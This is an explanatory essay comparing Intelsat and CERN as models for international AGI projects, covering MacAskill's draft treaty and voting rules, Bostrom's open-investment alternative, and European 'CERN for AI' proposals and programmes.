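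By then the Europeans had decided to build another rocket, Ariane. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* includes a remark by Hubert Curien, who later headed the European Space Agency, that he believed Symphonie had helped bring about that decision. Ministers approved Ariane in July 1973, and the two sides reached their agreement on Symphonie only in June 1974, so the launch contract cannot have been the cause. The years of argument over launches are a more likely influence. France also had wider reasons for wanting independence from the United States, and the failure of Europa II had left Europe without a large rocket of its own. Pelton gives a more commercial motive, the desire to sell launches to Intelsat.

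Both explanations are plausible, and Ariane eventually served both purposes. It first flew in 1979, and Intelsat used it to launch some of its fifth-generation satellites. Swope and Songer (2024), in *What Can We Learn from Ariane for Future Space Partnerships?*, credit the Ariane rockets with dominating the commercial launch market for a quarter of a century. American restrictions had protected Intelsat for several years, but they also encouraged Europe to build Ariane, which made the restrictions ineffective.

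### Competition and privatisation

Intelsat lost its near-monopoly gradually. Canada launched a domestic communications satellite in 1972, and the United States followed in 1974. The Soviet bloc's rival organisation, Intersputnik, remained small, and the more serious competition came from Intelsat's own members. Eutelsat, a European regional organisation, launched its first satellite in 1983. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat on international routes. Satellites kept their large price advantage over cables until 1988, when the first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic opened.

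Intelsat's pricing rules made competition harder to survive. It had to charge every country the same price for the same service, so when it cut prices to keep customers on the busy routes between rich countries, it also had to cut them in poor countries, where it had few competitors. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that rich members lost interest in supporting this arrangement. The end of the Cold War had also removed much of the US government's original reason for providing satellite service to the developing world. In 1998 Intelsat transferred five satellites to a new Dutch company that would compete with it, and in 2001 its members turned the rest of Intelsat into a private company.

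## How would an "Intelsat for AGI" work, and who would join it?

In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research group, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar treated Intelsat as a proof of concept and argued that both the leading country and its allies can gain more from a joint project than if the leader builds AGI alone. They did not say who should belong to an AGI version of Intelsat, how its members should vote or how its rules would be enforced. In January 2026 MacAskill answered most of those questions in a detailed design that included a draft treaty.

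### How AGI differs from satellites

The potential benefits of AGI are much larger than those of satellite communications. MacAskill and Hadshar put the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at more than $600 billion, and AGI could by definition do every kind of work. They argue that benefits on this scale would attract allies and also give a project more reason to share with outsiders. If only the members benefited, they could come to dominate everyone else, and a single agency could dominate the rest of its own government.

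The US government also had far more control over satellites in the 1960s than it has over AI. The Defense Department and NASA developed much of the early technology, and the government controlled all the rockets. Private companies lead AI development and own almost all the specialised chips it requires. MacAskill and Hadshar expect governments to become more involved as AI requires more money and electricity and becomes more important to armed forces, but cannot say how soon. Until then, a government that signed an AGI treaty would be promising researchers and data centres it does not control.

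The United States needs its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. In 1964 it needed other countries to reserve radio frequencies and allow ground stations, but it did not need their technology. Today TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines that TSMC cannot replace. MacAskill and Hadshar think this makes a joint project more valuable to both sides. But the Intelsat talks went quickly partly because Europe had so little to bargain with. Stronger allies may hold out for better terms, so talks over AGI might lack the speed that makes Intelsat attractive as a model.

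### MacAskill's design

MacAskill published the design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it work in progress, from research he does not plan to continue, and he is sure that many of the details are wrong. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, he adds that he is now more hesitant about the whole idea. He thinks an "intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast, may be milder than he had expected. He also thinks companies may have enough commercial reason to make AI do what people intend.

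The argument for the project is strongest if an intelligence explosion is severe. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* that the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), whoever ran the project could decide what the AI was for and disarm everyone else. They would prefer several democracies to hold that power rather than a company, because company boards have never governed political power and a chief executive might ignore them. One reader replied that no democracy has faced such a temptation either, and that officials in charge of AGI might use it for themselves.

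MacAskill and Hadshar support their preference with a calculation. Suppose each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to become an autocrat. If four leaders would have to conspire to turn the project into an autocracy, the chance that all four want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent, which is doubtful if they respond to the same events. The result also depends on how many leaders have to agree, which may be far fewer than the number of members.

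The design has nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing arrangement. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany qualify because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan supplies more than any of them, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chance that China will join. Taiwan could invest later under the name "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a discount in return for providing chip factories. China, the EU and very large companies could also become non-founding members.

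The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half of it divided equally among them and half according to population. India, with nearly 18% of the world's people, would get roughly 0.9%, about half the average for founders other than the United States. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to non-founding countries and companies, to pay for successive training runs. All owners would share the profits, but only countries could vote.

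Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty limits training outside the project to 10²⁷ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs, and lets the project change this limit. A member could exceed it only with the project's approval, and with oversight to verify that its model could not do much to automate AI research. MacAskill leaves open how the project would detect or stop a state that broke the ban.

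A non-member would be in good standing if it verifiably kept to the same limit and did not attack members. It would receive its share of the profits, and it could buy cheap, restricted access to the project's models and trade in AI products. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. They would exclude countries that were neither members nor in good standing from AI-related trade.

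Like Intelsat, the project would hire outside companies to do the technical work. MacAskill suggests Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and wants to give them training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise have. He hopes this would put the project far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments without being overtaken. He accepts that AGI would arrive sooner as a result. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue, so governments that wait may find it politically impossible to fund an even larger one.

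### Who could outvote whom

Most decisions would need only a simple majority, which the United States would hold on its own. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) justifies this by arguing that giving other countries real influence over just a few decisions can provide most of the benefits of an international project.

Those major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. They include:

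- which company develops AGI;
- limits on the values and rules that developers train the AI to follow;
- when to deploy a model or release its weights;
- which countries are in good standing;
- changes to the treaty.

The United States could always block a major decision, since everyone else together would have at most 48% of the votes. Any four founders could also block one, however few votes they had. These could be the four chip-making founders, or Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Countries outside the founding group would have much less power. Even if every share carried a vote, they would hold 33% between them, just short of the third needed to block a decision. China could buy the whole 23% and still not be able to stop something all nine founders wanted.

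The balance changes if companies buy the shares on sale, because shares owned by companies carry no votes. The following table assumes that countries in good standing vote with their 10%.

| Who buys the 23% | Total votes | US share of votes (%) | Further votes the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments buy all of it | 100 | 52.0 | 14.7 |
| Governments and companies buy half each | 88.5 | 58.8 | 7.0 |
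| Companies buy all of it | 77 | 67.5 | None |

If companies bought all the shares on sale, the United States alone would have 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds, and the founders' rule would be the only check on it. Governments could prevent this by buying a little more than one percentage point, since 52 is exactly two-thirds of 78. But the United States might also have 52 of 77 votes at the beginning, before the project had sold any shares. If countries in good standing could not vote and companies held the rest, it would have 52 of 67 votes, or 77.6%. The draft treaty suggests that these countries could not vote, because it lists influence over decisions among the benefits that only members get.

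The draft treaty omits the founders' rule, so the United States could sometimes deploy a model, declare a country out of good standing or rewrite the treaty without anyone else's consent. The omission is probably an oversight, since MacAskill includes the rule in his main proposal. But without it, one leader could misuse the project's major powers, whereas with it six would have to conspire. On the assumptions of MacAskill and Hadshar's calculation, the risk of misuse would rise from about 0.006% to 20%.

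Intelsat avoided this weakness by setting its threshold a fixed margin above the largest member's votes. MacAskill could adopt the same rule. He could also count the companies' shares in the total without letting anyone vote with them. The United States would then always need another 14.7 points.

### Kill switches and split weights

Voting rules would protect the allies only if the United States still obeyed them after the project had built AGI. MacAskill therefore also proposes physical safeguards. Half the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

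MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse this, and Forethought offers a milder version suggested by Lukas Finnveden. Each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy its own if it thought others were breaking the agreement. Doing so would leave the American chips running, so it could slow a country that seized the project but might not stop it. For the original version, MacAskill does not specify how many leaders would have to act together to use the switch. If one leader could use it alone, any of the nine governments could halt the project over a quarrel.

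The project would also encrypt the model weights and distribute parts among the founders, so that two-thirds of them would have to agree to decrypt the weights. MacAskill suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing. For nine founders and a threshold of six, the method starts with a random polynomial of degree five, a curve whose value at zero is the secret key. Each founder receives one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore the key, while five points leave every possible key equally likely.

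This would protect a stored model well, but a computer needs usable weights to train or run the model. A government that controlled the building might be able to copy them then, unless the chips prevented it. MacAskill proposes the scheme only "if technically feasible". When a reader worried that a multinational project would leak, Forethought replied that members could require strict security from contractors and share less technical information than Intelsat did. It also argued that countries with a place in the project would have less reason to develop frontier AI themselves.

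### Why would the United States and its allies join?

The main attraction for the United States is a monopoly on AGI that it would largely control. Its allies would help pay for the project and provide researchers, some of whom might refuse to work for a purely American one. MacAskill thinks that even American researchers might accept strict security more willingly if the project were international. The allies could also give the project priority for advanced chips and perhaps refuse to sell those chips to anyone else.

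Cost-sharing would probably save the United States less than it appears to. Suppose the project costs $1 trillion and countries in good standing receive their 10% free. If the others pay in proportion to their shares, the United States pays about $578 billion, the other founders $167 billion and outside buyers $256 billion. The United States would pay 42% less than if it funded the project alone, but MacAskill wants the project to be at least three times as large as the alternative. If cost rises in proportion to size, the American share of a project three times as large would be about 1.7 times the full cost of the smaller one.

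The supply of chips is a better reason to share control. Money alone cannot quickly replace ASML's machines, and an agreement could persuade suppliers to expand by guaranteeing them customers for years ahead. But the United States might get much of this through ordinary contracts and alliances. MacAskill therefore also considers what the allies could threaten if it refused to share AGI:

- withholding chips or the machines that make them, or selling them to China;
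- forbidding their citizens to work on American AI;
- closing their markets to American AI products;
- building a rival project, an "Airbus for AGI".

He even includes cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war. He admits that governments would not consider much of this today, but argues that they would behave differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all their power. He also thinks weak threats might be enough, because the allies would ask for so little. In 1964 the Europeans got a share of Intelsat even though they could not build a rival.

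Withholding ASML's machines is probably the allies' strongest threat, but it would work slowly because chips already in American data centres would keep running. Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips and would not be in the founding coalition. The United States could also retaliate, because ASML depends on American components and most of the proposed founders depend on American military protection. Their alliance with the United States might not survive a serious threat to supply China.

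MacAskill thinks American leaders are more likely to expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet than to take an intelligence explosion seriously. In the first case, they would care more about sharing costs, which is a fairly weak reason to make an agreement. In the second, the allies would have much more reason to use drastic threats, and MacAskill thinks the United States would give up more and an agreement would be more likely. But the United States would also have more reason to keep AGI for itself, which could make a bargain harder.

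The allies have simpler reasons to join. If the United States is going to build AGI anyway, joining would give them a few votes and a share of the profits that they wouldn't otherwise have. The ban on outside training would affect them little if they had no leading AI company. China would have to give up far more in return for a minority share in a project run mainly by the United States.

### Giving up control later

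MacAskill's draft copies Intelsat by giving the United States control at first in exchange for a later renegotiation. Members would have to replace this interim treaty within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived. MacAskill and Hadshar think people will be able to design better permanent institutions once they have had more time and can ask AGI for help.

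The negotiators of 1964 all expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could look forward to renegotiating from a stronger position. In their report for Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar concede that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its dominance in AI is likely to grow. A growing lead is a bigger problem for the allies, because the United States would have to keep its promise when they were least able to insist on it. They can withhold chipmaking equipment now, but that will matter less once the project has enough chips to build AGI. The draft treaty also has no fallback if the members miss the deadline.

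The allies would be safer if renegotiation began before AGI, for example on a fixed date or once AI could do a certain share of AI research. They could also insist that the first treaty include some permanent terms. Either measure would reduce the early freedom that is supposed to persuade the United States to sign.

### Bostrom's alternative: shares in AI companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks a treaty organisation may be unnecessary. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that companies develop AGI under government regulation, while investors worldwide, including foreign governments, buy their shares. Bostrom points out that the world already works roughly like this, since anyone with money and access to a stock market can buy shares in Alphabet or Meta.

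His fullest example is a single American company, "AGI Corp", though the model could also include several competing companies. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could buy its shares, perhaps up to 20% each. Some shares would carry more votes than others. For example, the company might sell ordinary shares to everyone but reserve shares with ten or a thousand votes for citizens of countries that had accepted rules for responsible AI. The American government could still forbid unsafe products or stop development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell.

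Bostrom also wants to place data centres in several countries, partly to make them harder to seize. His version of the kill switch fills the gap in MacAskill's. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. If there were nine countries and the data centres needed messages from at least four, any six countries could shut the system down by withholding theirs, but no smaller group could.

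Bostrom thinks his model would be quicker to set up than an Intelsat for AGI, because company law already exists and governments could add a treaty later. Private investors could provide the money, and AI companies would probably prefer this model to doing contract work for an international body. He also argues that private ownership makes the US government less likely to seize the company, because rich and influential Americans would own shares alongside foreigners and would lose money if it did.

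He accepts that some countries might still prefer an Intelsat. It could seem more legitimate than a foreign corporation, and it could spare members American tax on their profits. China might also be more willing to close its own projects in favour of an intergovernmental one. Neither model would stop rival projects without further agreements.

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to defend the fairness of open investment. This measure of inequality runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. It would be about 0.96 for a nationalised American project, even if all Americans benefited equally, because 95.8% of the world's people would have no share in it.

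An Intelsat for AGI would do better than either on this measure. If each government's share belongs equally to its citizens, as Bostrom assumes for the United States, and the shares outside the founding group are spread evenly over the rest of the world, the coefficient for MacAskill's division is about 0.6. If a handful of wealthy investors bought the entire 23% instead, the coefficient would be about 0.85. Open investment therefore looks fair compared with an American monopoly, but less so compared with the international project that Bostrom also argues against.

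When Bostrom posted *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that no foreign government could trust an American guarantee under President Trump. Bostrom called this an overstatement and pointed to the continuing demand for American assets. He suggested that investors might trust American property law even if they had lost confidence in the government's other promises. The reader replied that he bought American assets for lack of a better choice, and that buying them showed no faith in how the United States would govern AI.

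Wei Dai, who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, objected to rewarding founders and investors who had made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replied that governments could tax enormous gains more heavily, but that there should be a presumption against confiscating money from people who had followed the existing rules. Another reader feared that AGI Corp would become powerful enough to prevent any later reform, although Bostrom intends the model only for the period before superintelligence. A member of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) preferred to halt development before anyone built superintelligence, but Bostrom thinks people are more likely to make AI safe than to shut it down.

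American law protects foreign shareholders better than it protects treaty partners. Congress can override a treaty in domestic law by passing a later statute, but the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. The government can still take the property, so a foreign government that had invested in AGI Corp might get its money back but lose its votes. Compensation would be of little use if it had bought the shares to keep the United States from controlling AGI alone.

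## What did CERN pool, and what would a "CERN for AI" pool?

Intelsat sold telephone circuits and paid its members a return. CERN has almost nothing to sell, and countries that contribute nothing can use its published results as freely as those that fund it. Yet "CERN for AI" is a far more popular slogan than "Intelsat for AGI", and people have applied it to projects that have little in common with CERN or with one another.

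### How CERN began

In the late 1940s many of Europe's best physicists were leaving for the United States, where the government paid for accelerators that no European country could match. Some of those who stayed disliked the secrecy that came with the American money. According to Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look*, Enrico Fermi offered Edoardo Amaldi a professorship in Chicago in 1946. Amaldi, who had given up fission research in 1942 to stay out of the war effort, was shocked by the secrecy around Fermi's work and refused. He later helped found CERN.

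The French physicist Louis de Broglie called for a shared European laboratory in December 1949, but the idea gained official backing only after Isidor Rabi, an American Nobel laureate, took it up. Rabi had helped set up Brookhaven, a laboratory near New York shared by several universities. He had also discussed the international control of atomic energy with Oppenheimer in the winter of 1945, shortly before the Acheson–Lilienthal report. In June 1950 he was an American delegate to the general conference of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. There he proposed that UNESCO help countries form regional research laboratories, and the conference agreed. Pierre Auger, who ran UNESCO's science department, used the resolution to bring European physicists and officials together. Eleven governments set up a provisional council in February 1952, and twelve signed a permanent convention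 the following year.

The historian John Krige argues in *American Hegemony and the Postwar Reconstruction of Science in Europe* (2006) that Rabi's proposal also served American foreign policy. Building up science in western Europe would strengthen the alliance against the Soviet Union. A joint laboratory would let West German physicists return to nuclear research alongside their neighbours, while the Allies still restricted such work in Germany. The laboratory would have no reactors and no secrets, so it would not help anyone build a bomb, and American physicists could use everything it discovered. European scientists and officials wanted the laboratory for their own reasons and designed it themselves, and Krige does not claim that Washington imposed it on them.

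Krige's argument helps explain why the United States, the leading scientific power, encouraged a laboratory that would soon compete with its own. It had little to lose, because it would get CERN's results anyway. It could not expect to get the results of a European AI laboratory that did not share its model weights.

### Who paid and who decided

CERN's founding treaty appears in the UK Foreign Office's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960). Members pay in proportion to their national income, averaged over three years, and revise the scale every three years. Under the original text, no member had to pay more than 25% of the cost of the basic programme. France and Britain started at 23.84% each, West Germany at 17.70% and Italy at 10.20%. The other eight members paid the remaining 24.42%, with Greece paying the least, at 0.97%.

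Each state nevertheless had one vote in the governing Council, which took most decisions by simple majority. The seven smallest contributors could outvote the other five while paying 19.4% of the costs. With Sweden, they had the two-thirds majority needed to appoint the director or change the scale of contributions, and still paid less than a quarter. In Intelsat, where votes depended on investment, the same countries would have had almost no influence.

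The large contributors probably accepted this because they had little to fear from losing a vote. They might get a different accelerator from the one they wanted, or a bigger bill, but no Council decision could weaken their armies or ruin an industry. They also did not have to pay for anything beyond the basic programme, and they could leave after seven years. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as amended in 1971, has stricter rules on money. The budget now needs the approval of two-thirds of the states voting, and members choose which programmes to join.

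Starting CERN was much easier than starting Baruch's authority would have been. The Convention took effect once seven states had ratified it, provided that they would pay at least 75% of the contributions and included Switzerland, the host state. Only Switzerland could have stopped the project by itself, because even if France or Britain had stayed out, the remaining states would have reached 76%.

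CERN's members could still run their own accelerators, and its Convention required CERN to avoid duplicating their work as far as possible.

### Article II and the break with Russia

Article II of the Convention says that CERN shall have "no concern with work for military requirements" and that its results must be "published or otherwise made generally available". The second rule reinforces the first, since it is hard to do secret weapons research in a laboratory that publishes everything.

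Neither rule restricted what members did outside CERN. Britain had tested its first atomic bomb in 1952 and went on building bombs after it joined. Article III let any state withhold information if it thought sharing it would harm its security. CERN stayed civilian mainly because its founders chose high-energy particle physics, a field that armies had little use for.

CERN was drawn into politics despite its civilian purpose. The Soviet Union never joined, but Soviet and later Russian physicists worked there for decades, and Russia became an observer. Chatham House, the London think tank, notes that CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Council let CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia expire on 30 November 2024, which ended the work of several hundred scientists from Russian institutes there. It kept a separate agreement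 with the international institute at Dubna, near Moscow.

The break hurt those scientists but posed little risk to CERN. Russia lost access to the machines, though its physicists can still read the published results. Expelling a member from an AI project would be riskier, because the project could not take back weights the member had copied or methods its researchers had learned.

### Four projects with one name

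Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, first publicly suggested a "CERN for AI" at a UN summit in Geneva in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). By October 2023, Marcus was arguing for one devoted to AI safety in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI*. By then, others had given the phrase many different meanings. Wright complained as a result that it was unclear whether the proposals were meant to make AI safer or more capable, in *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping*, a student project from the same autumn. Wright also warned that the comparison might lead people to think, wrongly, that they knew how to build such an institution.

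The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, later catalogued 14 proposals and 3 existing projects that had used the label. A commenter on the forum post *A CERN for AI is a distraction* wrote a summary of the catalogue with the AI model Claude. According to this summary, the label has meant a public counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way to secure computing power for Europe, and a joint project to build frontier models. Sorting the proposals by what they would build gives a similar list and makes them easier to compare with CERN.

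**A shared academic facility** would be the most like CERN. University researchers lack the compute for large AI experiments, much as European physicists once lacked accelerators. In its *CERN for AI* campaign, CLAIRE, an association of European AI researchers since renamed Cairne, asks for large public investment in infrastructure that the public would own and run. The EU's science advisers proposed a more modest institute, EDIRAS, to develop AI tools for scientists. Science|Business reported that its sites would be spread across the continent, which would please more governments but might scatter the effort. A shared facility could publish its work and would not need to beat any company. But it would do little to control dangerous AI, because companies could carry on as before.

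**A safety laboratory** would study how to make AI reliable and how to test it. Chatham House sees a case for one because companies may not produce enough of what everybody needs, such as robustness tests, auditing tools and data for finding biases. The laboratory would need its own data centres and privileged access to the companies' models and training data. This is a big difference from CERN, which owns its machines and studies particles that belong to nobody. Ho and colleagues raised the problem of access, but good researchers might also not want to work somewhere that was always behind. Chatham House adds that some risks appear only once people are using a product, and a laboratory is badly placed to notice those.

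**A European competitor** would build advanced models so that Europe depended less on American and Chinese ones. This meaning of "CERN for AI" has attracted the most political support in Brussels.

**A merger** would combine the leading projects into one. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a proposal to move all frontier training into a single facility. Countries could import large numbers of AI chips only if they accepted checks on how the chips were used. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a slower route. The United States and its allies would start with a pilot project, invest more if it went well, merge the remaining projects into it, and only then negotiate with adversaries.

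Some company leaders like the idea in principle. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other company agreed. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes his reply: "I think so." He added that he had always dreamed of developers working together scientifically as AGI approached.

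*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that such a merger would help safety but won't happen, because the heads of the companies have too much ego to work together. Even Mistral, a French company well behind the leaders, would probably resist. A new European laboratory is more likely, but the post predicts it would be two or three generations behind and do little for safety. It recommends instead that governments agree on red lines and then create an inspectorate. The post is persuasive about the obstacles to a merger, but the same companies would presumably also resist an inspectorate strong enough to stop them.

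### A European laboratory for €30–35 billion

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has worked out the European version in most detail. It put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, mainly for competitive compute, in an earlier report, the International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*. CFG's *EU needs a CERN moment* compares this to a third of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund. Because Horizon Europe's budget covers seven years, the laboratory would cost nearly four-fifths as much per year as the whole fund.

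Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, set out how it would work. Its mission would be general-purpose AI that people can trust, and it would have four kinds of programme:

- basic research on making AI reliable and on understanding how models reach their answers;
- scaling up the most promising methods into advanced systems;
- applications to social problems;
- hardware.

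Petropoulos and colleagues take the research structure from ARPA, the American defence research agency that paid for the forerunner of the internet, and say it cannot copy CERN's. Such an agency hires programme directors for a few years and gives them money and wide freedom to choose projects, most of which universities and companies carry out. The proposed European laboratory would fund outside work this way and also employ its own teams to handle security-sensitive research and combine the best results. Departing from CERN's structure makes sense because physicists can usually agree on which accelerator they need next and then spend ten years building it, while AI researchers do not agree on how to make a trustworthy model. It is therefore safer to back several approaches and drop those that fail.

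Member countries would keep final control through a board of their representatives. Two independent boards of experts would publicly assess the laboratory's work, one checking it against the mission and the other dealing with scaling and deployment. The first members would be EU and European Economic Area countries, with trusted research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Membership would have tiers, so that more countries could join later without getting access to sensitive technology.

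Petropoulos and colleagues would prefer to set up a "CERN for AI" as a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private body that the EU can create under its own treaties. This would be quicker than negotiating a new treaty, but it would give non-EU countries a weaker position than members have at CERN. A change to CERN's Convention needs every member's acceptance, whereas the EU could amend the law behind a Joint Undertaking without the consent of Britain, Switzerland or Canada.

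The larger doubt is whether the money would be enough. Petropoulos and colleagues note that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone. They reply that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just produced a strong model with relatively few resources, and that new training methods were giving newcomers a chance. But the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, says in a later paper, *Frontier AI initiative*, that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold every year. At that rate, the cost would be about twelve times as high after two years, and a fixed budget that kept up with the leading companies at first would be far behind by the time it ran out.

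At least one early supporter, who co-wrote a "CERN for AI" proposal, later said in a comment on the newsletter Silicon Continent that they had "definitely moved away" from a publicly funded effort to compete directly at the frontier. They still thought Europe should build more compute.

### Brundage's pooled civilian effort

Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, makes a more ambitious proposal in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. Many countries and companies would pool their resources in one civilian project, which would in time become the world's leading developer of advanced AI. The project could have sites in several countries. It would start with a small coalition and add members steadily.

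The coalition would work in this order:

1. design and build highly secure chips and data centres;
2. speed up safety research and agree on a plan for going well beyond human intelligence;
3. carry out that plan;
4. distribute smaller versions of the resulting AI around the world.

Brundage puts security first because thieves, including reckless ones, could otherwise take whatever the project built. He thinks data centres can currently be large or secure, but not both. Some chips can already keep a model encrypted while it runs, but the protected part is too small for a frontier model. A single company has little power to make Nvidia change its designs while chips are in such demand, but governments could insist. At this stage the companies would not need to merge. They might share a site, its power supply and its guards while each kept its own chips, and the National Security Agency, the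 American electronic intelligence service, might regularly try to break in.

Brundage gives two practical reasons for pooling. First, the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one project today, which may not be the one with the most capable AI. Second, as MacAskill also argues, a project with a big lead could slow down for safety without being overtaken, even by a small rival that ignored safety. Brundage also gives a moral reason, that everyone in the world would be exposed to the risks of superhuman AI and so deserves a share of the benefits.

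The argument about the lead is the most important, and it also makes the plan hard to carry out. A coalition that most leading companies refused to join would be just one more competitor. It might make the race worse if outsiders saw it as an attempt to get ahead, which is one reason Brundage wants the security work to be public. He says little about why the leading companies should give up their position, and he describes the steps assuming that several major players have already decided to take part.

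He isn't sure the plan is right, and says it has a low "policy readiness level" because nobody has worked out how to fit it to the interests of companies and governments. He also leaves open how members would vote and what kind of body the project would be, and he may stop calling it a CERN for AI.

### What carries over from CERN

| | CERN | Petropoulos and colleagues | Brundage |
|---|---|---|---|
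| What members pool | Money for accelerators | Money, compute and researchers | Security and safety work first, then AI development |
| Who takes part | Governments | The EU, governments and companies | Governments and companies |
| Main rivals | Other public laboratories | Commercial AI companies | Any developer that stays outside |
| What stays secret | Nothing | Sensitive in-house work | Weights and perhaps training methods |
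| Voting | One vote per state | Through a board of member states | Left open |

Under both AI plans, members would share equipment, as CERN's members do, and the plans could also borrow some of CERN's rules. CERN bases contributions on national income, and doing the same would spare members a yearly argument over how much each should pay. CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government, and its members promise not to influence them. These protections would be at least as valuable in an AI laboratory.

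The comparison is weaker in other respects. CERN had no commercial rivals, so it could take a decade to build the Large Hadron Collider, with more than 10,000 scientists and engineers contributing, and still make the discoveries it was designed for. Chatham House points out that an AI laboratory could grow faster by adding chips a few at a time. It would need to, because a European model that arrived two years late might attract few users. Brundage would remove the problem by bringing the rivals into the project. CERN never tried this, and it worked well without the United States and the Soviet Union as members.

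CERN also had no reason to fear theft, since an accelerator is too big to steal and anyone can read the results. An AI laboratory would have to guard its models' weights, so both plans give up some of CERN's openness. Petropoulos and colleagues would keep sensitive research in-house. Brundage considers splitting up knowledge of training methods so that no single leaker or defector could reveal everything, but worries that this would make the project harder for outsiders to trust. Scientists like Amaldi, who turned down Chicago because of its secrecy, might turn down a CERN for AI for the same reason.

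Article II would be just as hard to transfer. CERN could avoid military work by choosing which machines to build, but a civilian AI project would have to control who used its general-purpose models and for what. That would take continuous supervision, which CERN has never needed.

### What the EU has launched

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, adopted the comparison in 2024. At a summit in Paris in February 2025 she said, "We want to replicate the success of CERN in Geneva" (quoted in Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*). She announced a €200 billion investment drive that included AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training advanced models. Swissinfo noted that Switzerland, which hosts CERN, might play only a limited part because it is outside the EU.

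The gigafactories are still at or just past the bidding stage. The EU opened its call for up to seven of them on 30 July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). The EU and its member states hope to raise over €10 billion of public money and expect this to attract another €20 billion from private investors (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*). When bidding opened, only about €1 billion of the €30 billion was committed, and the chips would still be American (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, 2026). The €30 billion total happens to match the lower end of CFG's estimate for a single laboratory, but the EU would divide it among as many as seven sites and has no common research programme for them.

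The science programme, RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), began as a pilot in November 2025. It is meant to coordinate and support researchers who use AI in science or study AI itself. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, said in its *RAISE the bar submission* that a well-designed RAISE could become the research hub of a CERN for AI. So far, RAISE mostly distributes grants.

France, Germany and the Commission also announced a Frontier AI Initiative, which they said would be the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world. CFG welcomed it as the missing piece, an organisation that could use the gigafactories' compute for research too sensitive to spread among universities. The founders planned to launch it in the first quarter of 2026. On 2 December 2026 the French presidency announced a very similar project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), in Élysée's *L'Europe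 lance EFAI* (2026). It is probably the same project under a new name.

Seven countries back EFAI. It will be a non-profit research laboratory that combines public computing time with €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion, with work expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

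Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead Cairne, had already accused the Commission of "playing with words". In an article from early 2026, Hoos and Irgens argue that none of the EU's programmes resembles CERN, and name six reasons for CERN's success:

- a treaty between governments;
- independence from industry, from any single country and from bodies such as the Commission;
- a Council with both scientific and political delegates;
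- large and stable funding for decades;
- a single main site;
- scientists who come for a time and then take their knowledge home.

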